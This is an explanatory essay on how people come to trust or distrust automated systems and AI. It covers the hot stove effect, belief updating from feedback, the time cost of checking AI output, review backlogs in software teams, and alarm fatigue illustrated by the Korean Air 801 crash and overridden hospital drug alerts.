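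An outside analyst might not settle the matter. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how to tell whether an algorithm would improve on human decisions when the records show outcomes only for the cases people chose to act on. Those choices may have depended on things the records leave out, such as how a patient looked. The paper's methods can then generally only narrow the answer to a range. Getting a single answer requires assuming that every kind of patient on record had some chance of being chosen and that, among patients of the same kind, the choice had nothing to do with the outcome. A hospital could avoid the problem by finding out what happened to patients who had no biopsy, since the doctor in the model always learns if she sees every result.

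### The hot stove effect

An older theory, the hot stove effect, comes closer to explaining why people abandon a good machine altogether. Denrell and March (2001) named it in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not, so they tend to discover when they have overrated something but not when they have underrated it. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of a person who has one bad meal at a good restaurant and never goes back.

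Suppose 100 operators each try a new machine on five jobs and keep it if it does at least three correctly. If the machine succeeds 80% of the time, about 6 operators will see two or fewer successes and drop it. Because they stop using it, they have no way to discover that they were unlucky. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, about 32 will keep it, but they will find out how bad it is as they use it. After a year, nearly all the operators who still misjudge their machine will be underrating it.

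In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell proves that the bias remains even when people use a doubted option less often rather than giving it up completely. He also shows that most learners who follow Bayes' rule will underestimate an option's value. The rule does not prevent this because they still choose which options to try.

The doctor's problem is different because what she sees depends on whether she does a biopsy, and she can do one against the machine's advice. After she stops following the machine, she still gets evidence about both its warnings and its all-clears. When she follows it, she no longer sees the cases it misses, so she can come to believe permanently in a worse machine, an error that the hot stove effect would correct. An operator who switches a machine off and sees nothing more of it, as in the hidden version of Gao and Lee's model, is in the hot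 stove situation.

Judging more slowly can weaken the hot stove effect. Denrell and March find that slow or imprecise learning makes people more willing to try new and risky options, but also more likely to stick with bad ones. If the operators above waited for twenty jobs before judging, they would wrongly reject fewer good machines but put up with more bad work in the meantime.

Another is to show people what they missed. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) had participants watch short videos of strangers and decide whether to trust each one in a game. Participants greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who learned how every stranger would have behaved became less cynical than those who learned this only about the strangers they had trusted. The study tested trust between people, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is with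 machines.

### What people do when they get feedback

If people fail to learn how good a machine is only because they lack evidence, then showing them every result should be enough to teach them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on their group. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they went along with the consistently right adviser 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the right adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time.

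Unlike the doctor, these participants probably could not have learned much about an adviser's quality from whether it agreed with them. Students in a pilot test got only 47% of the two-choice questions right, about what guessing would produce. The participants also relied heavily on the adviser at first, and less after they saw it make mistakes. It is also very easy to tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong. Holland and Neyedli's colour task suggested that smaller differences are harder to learn.

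In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults do ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. A simulated AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. Either way, they saw the AI's answer and the correct one afterwards, so they could still judge the AI's accuracy when they had overridden it. They then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

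Participants changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy was quite different. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three or four points higher. These estimates were a better predictor of whether participants used the AI than their confidence in themselves was.

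*The Belief Update Gate*, an August 2026 paper by the same researchers, reanalysed the 7,200 trials. After feedback, 67.3% of the estimates did not change, and 76.4% changed by less than five points. On a scale where 1 means that people update as Bayes' rule requires, the average response was 0.494 across all the trials that could be classified, but 0.949 among the estimates that changed. The lower average therefore seems to combine many estimates that did not change with a smaller number that changed by about the right amount. The 0.949 figure excludes the estimates that did not change, so it does not show that people are fundamentally good Bayesians.

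Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged report need not mean an unchanged belief. People may round their answers, ignore small changes or get tired of moving a slider. Their Bayesian benchmark shows how easily this could happen. It treats a person's opening belief as if it rested on S earlier answers:

belief = (S × opening belief + right answers so far) / (S + all answers so far)

When participants' responses gave no usable value for S, the researchers usually set it to 10. With that value, someone who starts at 70% should move only to 73% after one right answer. A person who thinks in steps of five or ten would not move the slider.

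Rounding is a less convincing explanation for people who never moved the slider in any of the 30 trials. If they started the grammar task at 70% and saw the AI get 3 answers out of 10 right, they should have ended at 50%, too large a change for rounding to hide. Their feedback was about as surprising as everyone else's. Yet their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task, while other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Some of them may not have learned, and others may have seen no reason to report what they had learned. The reanalysis did not model beliefs, reports and use of the AI together, so it doesn't show whether people with unchanged reports nevertheless changed how often they used the AI.

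## When does checking the machine's work cost more than it saves?

De Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor failed to learn because she saw too few results. Checking more of the machine's work could fix this, but it takes time, and an operator who checks enough may finish later than one without a machine.

### The break-even rule

A machine saves time on a task only if

D + C + qR < H

D is the time to get a draft from the machine, C is the time to check whether the draft is right, R is the time to repair a wrong one, and H is the time to do the whole task by hand. The error rate q is the share of drafts that are wrong.

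Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand. A machine drafts it in 2 minutes, but 20% of its drafts are wrong and each wrong draft takes 40 minutes to repair, so repairs average 8 minutes per draft. With a 20-minute check, the average total is 2 + 20 + 8 = 30 minutes, half the time it takes by hand. An operator who distrusts the machine enough to spend 60 minutes checking needs 2 + 60 + 8 = 70 minutes, 10 more than without the machine. Using the machine saves time only if the check takes less than 50 minutes.

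Even if the machine never made a mistake, the second operator's full recheck would bring the total to 62 minutes, compared with 60 without the machine. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) puts the maximum speedup at H/(D + C), however accurate the machine is. With a 20-minute check, that is 60/22, or about 2.7 times faster.

Extra checkers add to C in the same way. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that each new reader who wants to verify a document has to reconstruct its argument. If three people each spend 20 minutes on the report, the total is back to 70 minutes.

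*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, uses nearly the same rule but assumes that an expert redoes a failed task from scratch. Lijo reports that the experts took 404 minutes per task on average, and that reviewing a draft took 109. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's work 39% of the time. The model alone was about 90 times faster than the expert, but review and rework cut the speedup to 1.12 times. That figure is probably too low, because a draft can be usable without being better than the expert's. Even if every draft were usable, review time would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

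The rule can produce very different results for two jobs in the same office. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), AI agents took about 9 minutes on an accounts payable workpaper that takes an estimated 4 to 6 hours by hand, and 68% of their attempts passed a strict test. On accounts receivable, they took 12 minutes against 6 to 10 hours, but only 4% passed. If an auditor must redo every failed workpaper, and the manual time is the middle of each range, the agents save time on accounts payable as long as a check takes less than about three and a quarter hours. On accounts receivable, the check must take less than 8 minutes.

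### The review queue

A machine that saves time on each task can still produce work faster than a reviewer can check it. Suppose it writes ten drafts an hour and each takes 20 minutes to check. One reviewer can check three an hour, so the backlog grows by seven. After an eight-hour day, 56 drafts are waiting, and checking them would take nearly 19 hours. If the machine wrote twenty drafts an hour, the reviewer would still finish three and the backlog would grow by 17 an hour. To keep up with ten drafts an hour, the office would need four reviewers or a six-minute check.

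The queue delays reports, and the reviewer may be tempted to shorten the delay by approving drafts with little or no checking. The queue is not a loss in itself, because the reviewer could write only one report an hour by hand.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied code review at a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

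People were reviewing more code than before, but more code was also going unreviewed. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that got a written comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also spent about 20% longer in human review than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size.

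The company avoided a stall by letting much of the work skip human review. Engineers' output roughly doubled, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects and don't show whether code is becoming harder to maintain.

### Missed errors and unequal stakes

The break-even rule counts only the errors that a check finds. If a check finds a share s of them, and each missed error costs M minutes later on, the expected cost of using the machine is

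D + C + q[sR + (1 − s)M]

People also make mistakes when they do the work by hand, so the fair comparison is with H plus the cost of those mistakes. Suppose the 20-minute check catches three of every four errors, a full recheck catches them all, and 2% of reports written by hand are wrong. The expected cost per report, in minutes, is then:

| Cost of a missed error | No check | 20-minute check | Full recheck | By hand |
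|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14 | 31 | 70 | 61 |
| 10 hours | 122 | 58 | 70 | 72 |
| 50 hours | 602 | 178 | 70 | 120 |

The best policy changes from no check to a short check to a full recheck as the stakes rise. An operator who rechecks everything may therefore have good reason to, and may trust the machine no less than a colleague who checks nothing. Mistakes are expensive in law, and eDiscovery Today's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) describes the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj's argument that the cost of verifying text is the bottleneck in serious legal work, however fast AI can write it.

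Checkers may find far fewer than three errors in four. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged AI answers for factual mistakes, bias and unsafe actions. Working alone, they caught 36.7% of the wrong answers. With an AI assistant, they caught 20.6%, although their overall accuracy barely changed because they judged more of the right answers correctly. If the 20-minute check caught only 36.7% of errors, the middle row of the table would show 101 minutes for it, and it would be better to write the report by hand.

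Lijo works out how long a check should last, assuming that every further minute has the same chance of turning up an error that is still there. If κ is the average time it takes to find an error, the best length is

κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(M − R)

Below the error rate q†, checking takes more time than it saves. In the example where a missed error wastes ten hours, κ is about 14.4 minutes and q† is 2.6%. The best check lasts about 30 minutes and leaves 2.6% of reports wrong. If engineers cut the machine's error rate from 20% to 10%, the best check shortens to 20 minutes but still leaves 2.6% wrong. A better machine makes the work faster but no more accurate until its error rate falls below 2.6%. To be 95% sure that it has, someone must check about 115 drafts and find no errors.

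In this model, doubting a machine too much loses less time than trusting it too much. When the true error rate is 20%, an operator who thinks it is 40% checks each report for ten minutes longer than necessary but catches more errors, so the net loss is about 3 minutes per report. An operator who thinks it is 10% saves ten minutes of checking but misses more errors, for a net loss of more than 4 minutes.

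Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs, so the results are weak evidence about people. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, 30%, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. This fits the prediction that too much trust makes work faster and worse. But the reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, whereas the model recommends checks of intermediate length.

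### Why checking is hard to stop

Few operators could calculate how long a check should take, and those who could might still find it hard to stop on time. Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech, who studies how people work with automated systems, discusses this in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), first published in The Conversation. She uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy people spend checking whether AI output is accurate and appropriate, and links the term to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. The burden arises because people hand part of the work to a machine but remain responsible for all of it. David Woods, another cognitive engineer, described the same problem in 1985.

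Part of the burden is mental. People generally know when they have finished writing something, but a checker does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. In the example, a draft still has about a 6% chance of being wrong after one clean 20-minute check and about a 1.5% chance after a second. If a missed error wastes ten hours, a third check would take 20 minutes and save about 6 minutes on average. An operator who wants to be certain would still do the third check and then a fourth.

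Spot checks are even less reassuring in a long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a reviewer who can check only some of a document's claims. It finds that passing the check is weaker evidence of a correct document as the document grows, and is least reliable when errors are sparse. If one claim in a 20-claim summary is wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has an even chance of finding it. If the summary has 100 claims, the chance falls to one in ten.

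Feigh compares AI to a fast, polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice, so a checker gets few clues about where to look. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, found that all of a tool's output needed review when it gave no confidence signal. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share of output needing review fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the set limit in 17 of 20 configurations.

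Checking also takes longer than people plan for because they must repair each error they find and then check the repair. If repairs in the example go wrong as often as the original drafts, the average total rises from 30 minutes to 37. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake when the fix took more work.

She also describes a motivation problem. Writing produces visible progress, while an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong. When a machine usually performs well, people gradually become less vigilant and are more likely to miss rare errors than common ones, as airport security screeners do with unusual threats. The burden of checking can therefore lead operators to check for too long if they are worried or too little if they are bored.

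How much people check a machine's work seems to depend heavily on who will get the blame for mistakes. One engineer in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) had to go through AI results line by line because "I'm accountable for it", and felt that AI had made the work harder. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), people in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses described checking as a requirement of professional standards and outside accountability, not only a sign of general mistrust. Persuading such people that the machine is reliable might not shorten their checks much, because they would still have to answer for the result.

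### Does AI save time once people have checked it?

The best-known controlled study of experienced programmers found that their tasks took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 developers did in early 2025 on software they knew well. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) notes that METR's researchers attributed the slowdown partly to extra reviewing and to correcting the AI's suggestions.

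The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that a typical task took 19% longer but total hours rose by 24%. Under a stricter method that accounts for the small number of developers, the 19% increase was only just compatible with no effect. Despite the average slowdown, the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. Developers spent 14.9 minutes fixing AI-assisted work after review, compared with 9.7 minutes for other work, but this difference could be due to chance.

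In METR's follow-up in late 2025, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI. This is weak evidence of how much the tools had improved, because there were only nine of these developers and METR warned about selection in the new data. A study by He and colleagues has much more data, though not from a randomised trial. It estimates that by April 2026 AI had raised each developer's output about 1.5 times, with the largest gains among the heaviest users. That figure leaves out the extra load on reviewers. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of coding studies, reports a similar pattern. Most measures of time improved with AI, and the main exceptions were the time until a colleague reviewed the code and the time until it was merged.

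In office work, the results depend on the task. Lijo summarises an experiment with consultants, published in 2026 but done with the much older model GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants using it worked 25% faster and did better work. On a task that the researchers chose because the model handled it badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with AI and some training in how to use it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave about 25 more wrong answers per 100, so AI was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. By contrast, doctors using GPT-4 in a 2025 trial spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning.

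### How checking can be both rare and costly

Surveys suggest that many people hardly check AI output. In *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. In October 2026, the technology site TechRadar published two articles ten days apart that seem to contradict each other. One was headlined *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*, and the other said that barely any workers verify what AI tells them.

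Some of the contradiction comes from the questions. A person who has relied on AI output without evaluating it may have done so only once, on an email, and may still check every figure in a client report. Feigh notes that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of checking before deciding whether to do it, and the stakes table above suggests that skipping the check is often sensible when little depends on the result.

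Skipping a check also often leaves the work to someone else. *AI Debt* compares unchecked output to a loan that someone else frequently has to repay, and argues that organisations should measure the whole workflow, not only the time each user saves. According to Futurism, 40% of 1,150 office workers in one survey had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance, and dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that 40% of this burden passes between colleagues and 18% from staff to their managers. In science, *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) also describes authors who leave AI-assisted work for peer reviewers to check.

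Suppose ten colleagues each produce ten reports a week with a machine that gets 20% of them wrong. Three people check all their reports, spending 20 minutes on each, for a total of 10 hours. The other seven check nothing and send out 14 faulty reports, which each take the recipient 90 minutes to sort out, adding another 21 hours. A survey of these ten colleagues would find that most never check AI output, even though checking and correction take 31 hours a week.

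The software company that He and colleagues studied had both problems at once, with twice as many pull requests per reviewer and a smaller share of them reviewed at all. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang (2026) warn that if expert reviewers resign, companies may replace them with junior staff who are more willing to trust AI-generated work and approve it quickly. The review queue would get shorter, but more errors would reach users.

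## Why do false alarms lead operators to ignore true ones?

An alarm is meant to reduce checking, because operators need to look only when it sounds. If most alarms are false, operators have to make extra checks that find nothing, and they start to respond late or not at all. They may then miss a true alarm. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Even a very accurate machine can produce mostly false alarms if the danger it is built to detect is rare.

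### The arithmetic of rare hazards

A hit is an alarm for a real hazard, and a miss is a hazard that sets off no alarm. A false alarm sounds when there is no hazard. Most detectors measure something, such as temperature or height above the ground, and sound an alarm when the reading crosses a threshold. A more sensitive threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms.

Suppose one case in 1,000 is hazardous, and a detector catches 99% of hazards but also sounds in 5% of safe cases. Among 100,000 cases, it gives 99 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 51 is real. In general,

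share of alarms that are real = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of cases that are hazardous, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When hazards are rare, f matters much more than h. Raising the hit rate to 100% would add one true alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave only 100 false alarms and make about half of all alarms real. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) write in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that, in practice, even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give warnings that are mostly false.

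Engineers can reduce false alarms by building a better detector or by raising the alarm threshold on the existing one, which makes it miss more real hazards. The table shows this tradeoff between false alarms and hits for 100,000 cases. It uses the standard model from signal detection theory, in which readings from safe and hazardous cases form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
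|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |
| 0.1%, with a better detector | 99 | 1 | 100 | 50% |

Moving from 5% to 1% removes about 1,000 false alarms for each extra hazard missed. The next step removes about 65 for each, and the one after that only about 4. If operators answer every alarm, the best threshold depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more hazard.

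### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished between what operators do when an alarm sounds and what they do when it is silent. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, which he wrote with Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action while there is no alert. Lee and See define reliance more broadly, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for this tendency.

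Compliance with alarms should depend on how many of them are real, and reliance on silence should depend on how often silence means safety. At the most sensitive setting in the table, only one of the 94,906 cases in which the detector is silent is hazardous. An operator has good reason to relax when it is silent and to be sceptical when it sounds. If people reasoned this way, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance on silence.

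### How often do people answer?

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about half of the alarms if half were true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

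Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor strategy for people who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, answering a random 75% of them is the right choice 62.5% of the time, while answering all of them is right 75% of the time. If only 25% are true, matching is again right 62.5% of the time, and ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time. Missing a hazard usually does more harm than responding needlessly, which is another reason to answer every alarm.

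Matching would also change which threshold is best. If operators matched their responses to the reliability of the detector in the table, they would ignore nearly every alarm at the 5% setting and deal with only about 2 of the 100 hazards. They would deal with about 36 at the 0.1% setting and 51 at the 0.01% setting, even though the machine misses 40 at the 0.01% setting. This calculation extrapolates well beyond the range that Bliss and colleagues tested, and real operators often have other clues about which alarms to answer. But it shows how a designer who counts only the machine's misses could choose a threshold that is much too sensitive.

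### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared the two kinds of error directly in an experiment they reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and in a 2007 journal article. They asked 32 students to track a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure.

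One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these sounded for all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| Aid | Detection score | Average response time | Response time when the aid gave a true alarm |
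|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at telling failures from normal readings on the gauge than students with no aid. Those with the miss-prone aid did about as well as the unaided group, and they answered its alarms as quickly as if it had been perfect. Misses therefore did not seem to harm compliance.

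False alarms also made students rely less on the aid's silence. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet their tracking error before any failure or alarm averaged 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group, and 98 and 131 for the two groups without a faulty aid. They must have been checking the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole machine, or that people read the gauge ahead of time to prepare for the next alarm.

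The evidence that false alarms do harm is strongest for the gauge task. The difference in tracking error between the two faulty aids was not statistically clear, and the analysis included only seven or eight people per group. Other experiments have found that misses also reduce compliance a little.

The students responded to 93% of the true alarms, but slowly, probably because they checked the gauge first. More than half of the alarms were true, so the students had good reason not to ignore them. The experiment may also understate the harm from misses. Students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, but failures occurred in half the trials. People are unlikely to watch a gauge so closely if it shows a failure once in 1,000 cases.

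### The crash at Guam

An organisation may respond to false alarms by silencing them. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, hit a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam, a US island in the Pacific. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the official account, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801*, in 2000.

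It was night, and rain hid the airport. The glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, staying above a minimum height until they passed each marker. The captain, who had said he was sleepy, expected to land by sight and did not fully brief the crew on these steps. A controller had told the crew that the glideslope was unusable, but they kept discussing whether it was working. The captain ordered lower autopilot altitudes too early, and the aircraft descended below two of the minimum heights.

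About nine seconds before impact, the aircraft's own warning system alerted the crew that the plane was sinking too fast, and the first officer answered, "sink rate okay". He called for the captain to abandon the landing about a second later, but the captain did not give the order until about three seconds before impact.

A second warning system, on the ground, should have alerted controllers much sooner. It used radar to detect aircraft that were too low, and had covered a radius of 55 nautical miles since 1990. Because controllers were getting so many nuisance alarms, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed the software to suppress every alert within 54 miles, which left only the outermost mile covered. The FAA meant the change to be temporary, but it was in force from February 1995 until after the crash. FAA inspectors noted it in July 1995 as information that needed no action,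 and did not mention it in their 1997 report.

A simulation showed that the unrestricted system would have sounded an alarm 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the radar controller to tell the airport tower and for the tower to radio the crew. The warning might still not have reached the crew, because the radar controller was busy with other duties and had stopped monitoring the flight.

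The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to these failures. The NTSB also listed the suppressed alarm, and the FAA's poor management of it, as a contributing factor. A working alarm would not have prevented the crew's mistakes, but it would probably have given them a chance to recover.

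The FAA adjusted the system to reduce false alarms and restored it 17 days after the crash. Controllers then got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have had about 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash, so leaving the alarm on would not have guaranteed a quick response. Designers of automatic collision avoidance for fighter aircraft have faced the same problem.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

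Hospitals have much more data on ignored alarms, because their software records how staff respond. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may interrupt with a warning about an allergy, the dose or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) counted 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, of which staff overrode 98%.

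Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied 101,492 allergy alerts at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of all the alerts and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

Many of these alerts were probably unnecessary. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely. The lower figure seems the better guide because a dose given before the allergy was recorded may have caused the reaction, though even a later dose does not prove that the patient tolerated the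 drug.

Prescribers overrode 98.8% of alerts for patients who had no record of taking the drug, and 98.9% of the others. If they were judging each alert on its merits, they should have overridden a smaller share of the first group. The result fits what doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally: they expect false alarms and often pick a meaningless reason to get past them. Another possible explanation is that nearly all the alerts in both groups were irrelevant.

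Prescribers accept some kinds of alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about patients whose genes affect how they break down common painkillers. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 96% of alerts for patients with no record of taking such a painkiller, but only 40% for patients with one. A patient's history seemed to make a large difference to these decisions, though it made almost none in Birmingham.

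A doctor may override an alert without ignoring it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In about 88% of these overrides, the doctor's selected reason was a plan to measure the pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Doctors may have selected some of these reasons for convenience, but all are sensible responses to a single high reading. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) adds that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a known exception, and recommends that hospitals also track response times and later harm to patients.

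### When is it reasonable to ignore an alarm?

It makes sense to ignore an alarm if the harm it is likely to prevent is too small to justify the time spent checking it. If one alarm in 51 is real and each takes two minutes to check, an operator spends about 102 minutes for every hazard found. This is worthwhile if a missed hazard wastes ten hours, but not if it wastes one. If a missed hazard could kill someone, checking every alarm is worthwhile even when only one in 51 is real.

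Operators often know things the alarm system does not take into account. A doctor who knows that a patient took the same drug safely last month has a good reason to override an allergy alert, but that reason does not apply to the next patient. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, describe a study of anaesthesia in which staff ignored many alarms they took to be false. They note that ignoring such alarms is sometimes right but can lead people to ignore a real threat.

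The risk is greatest when operators habitually dismiss every alarm without checking it, because they are then in the loop Lee and See describe, where distrust leads to disuse, which reinforces the distrust.

### Better thresholds, graded alarms and visible evidence

Some alarms have faults that changing the threshold cannot fix. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital alert that went off when doctors started to review a patient's medications before the pharmacist had finished. Other alerts lack information about the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most of the alerts it examined were correct in content, but many did not matter for the particular patient. Using the patient's earlier prescriptions could make such a system a better detector (last row of the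 threshold table) and cut false alarms without adding many misses.

Graded alarms separate strong warnings from weak ones. The detector in the table could give a loud alarm at the 0.1% threshold and a quiet caution at the 5% threshold. Operators would then get 181 alarms, 45% of them real, and 4,913 cautions, about one in 270 of them real. The total number of false warnings stays the same, but the weak ones are less likely to discredit the strong ones. But 18 hazards would produce only a caution, which operators might well ignore. Some systems go further and display a probability.

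Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, describe graded alerts at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The system flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024. Doctors could ignore a reminder, but a warning generally required them to revise the prescription or give a reason, and a mandatory alert blocked the prescription until they revised it. The hospital stopped 0.99% of prescriptions after reminders, 54.2% after warnings and 96.9% after mandatory alerts.

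These figures mostly reflect how hard it was to proceed at each level, and are weak evidence of how far doctors trusted the alerts. The type of problem also mattered. The hospital stopped 68% of the prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but fewer than 2% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. Blocking a prescription is effective if the alert is right, but it leaves the doctor unable to correct a wrong alert.

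In April 2024, pharmacists revised the children's dose limits for a nasal spray, and the number of prescriptions flagged for it rose from between 2 and 4 a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, the hospital stopped 85% of the prescriptions flagged for the spray. The share of all flagged prescriptions that it stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, then fell to 33% by December. Doctors may therefore accept many more alerts if each points to a specific error that is easy to fix.

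*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review, reports that single-site studies have shown the feasibility of graded alerts and of software that learns from each prescriber's responses which alerts to suppress. Such software seems risky where people override nearly every alert. At the Birmingham hospital, it would learn to suppress warnings of life-threatening reactions almost as readily as warnings of itching.

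Showing the evidence behind an alarm could make it quicker to check. In Dixon and colleagues' study, students took more than a second longer to answer true alarms when the aid also gave false ones, and a clearer gauge might have reduced the delay. An allergy alert could likewise show when the patient last had the drug and whether they reacted to it, so that a doctor could dismiss a needless alert in seconds and still see the others. The hospital studies above did not compare alerts with and without such evidence, so they do not show how much it would help.

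## Do people doubt machines more than the machines deserve?

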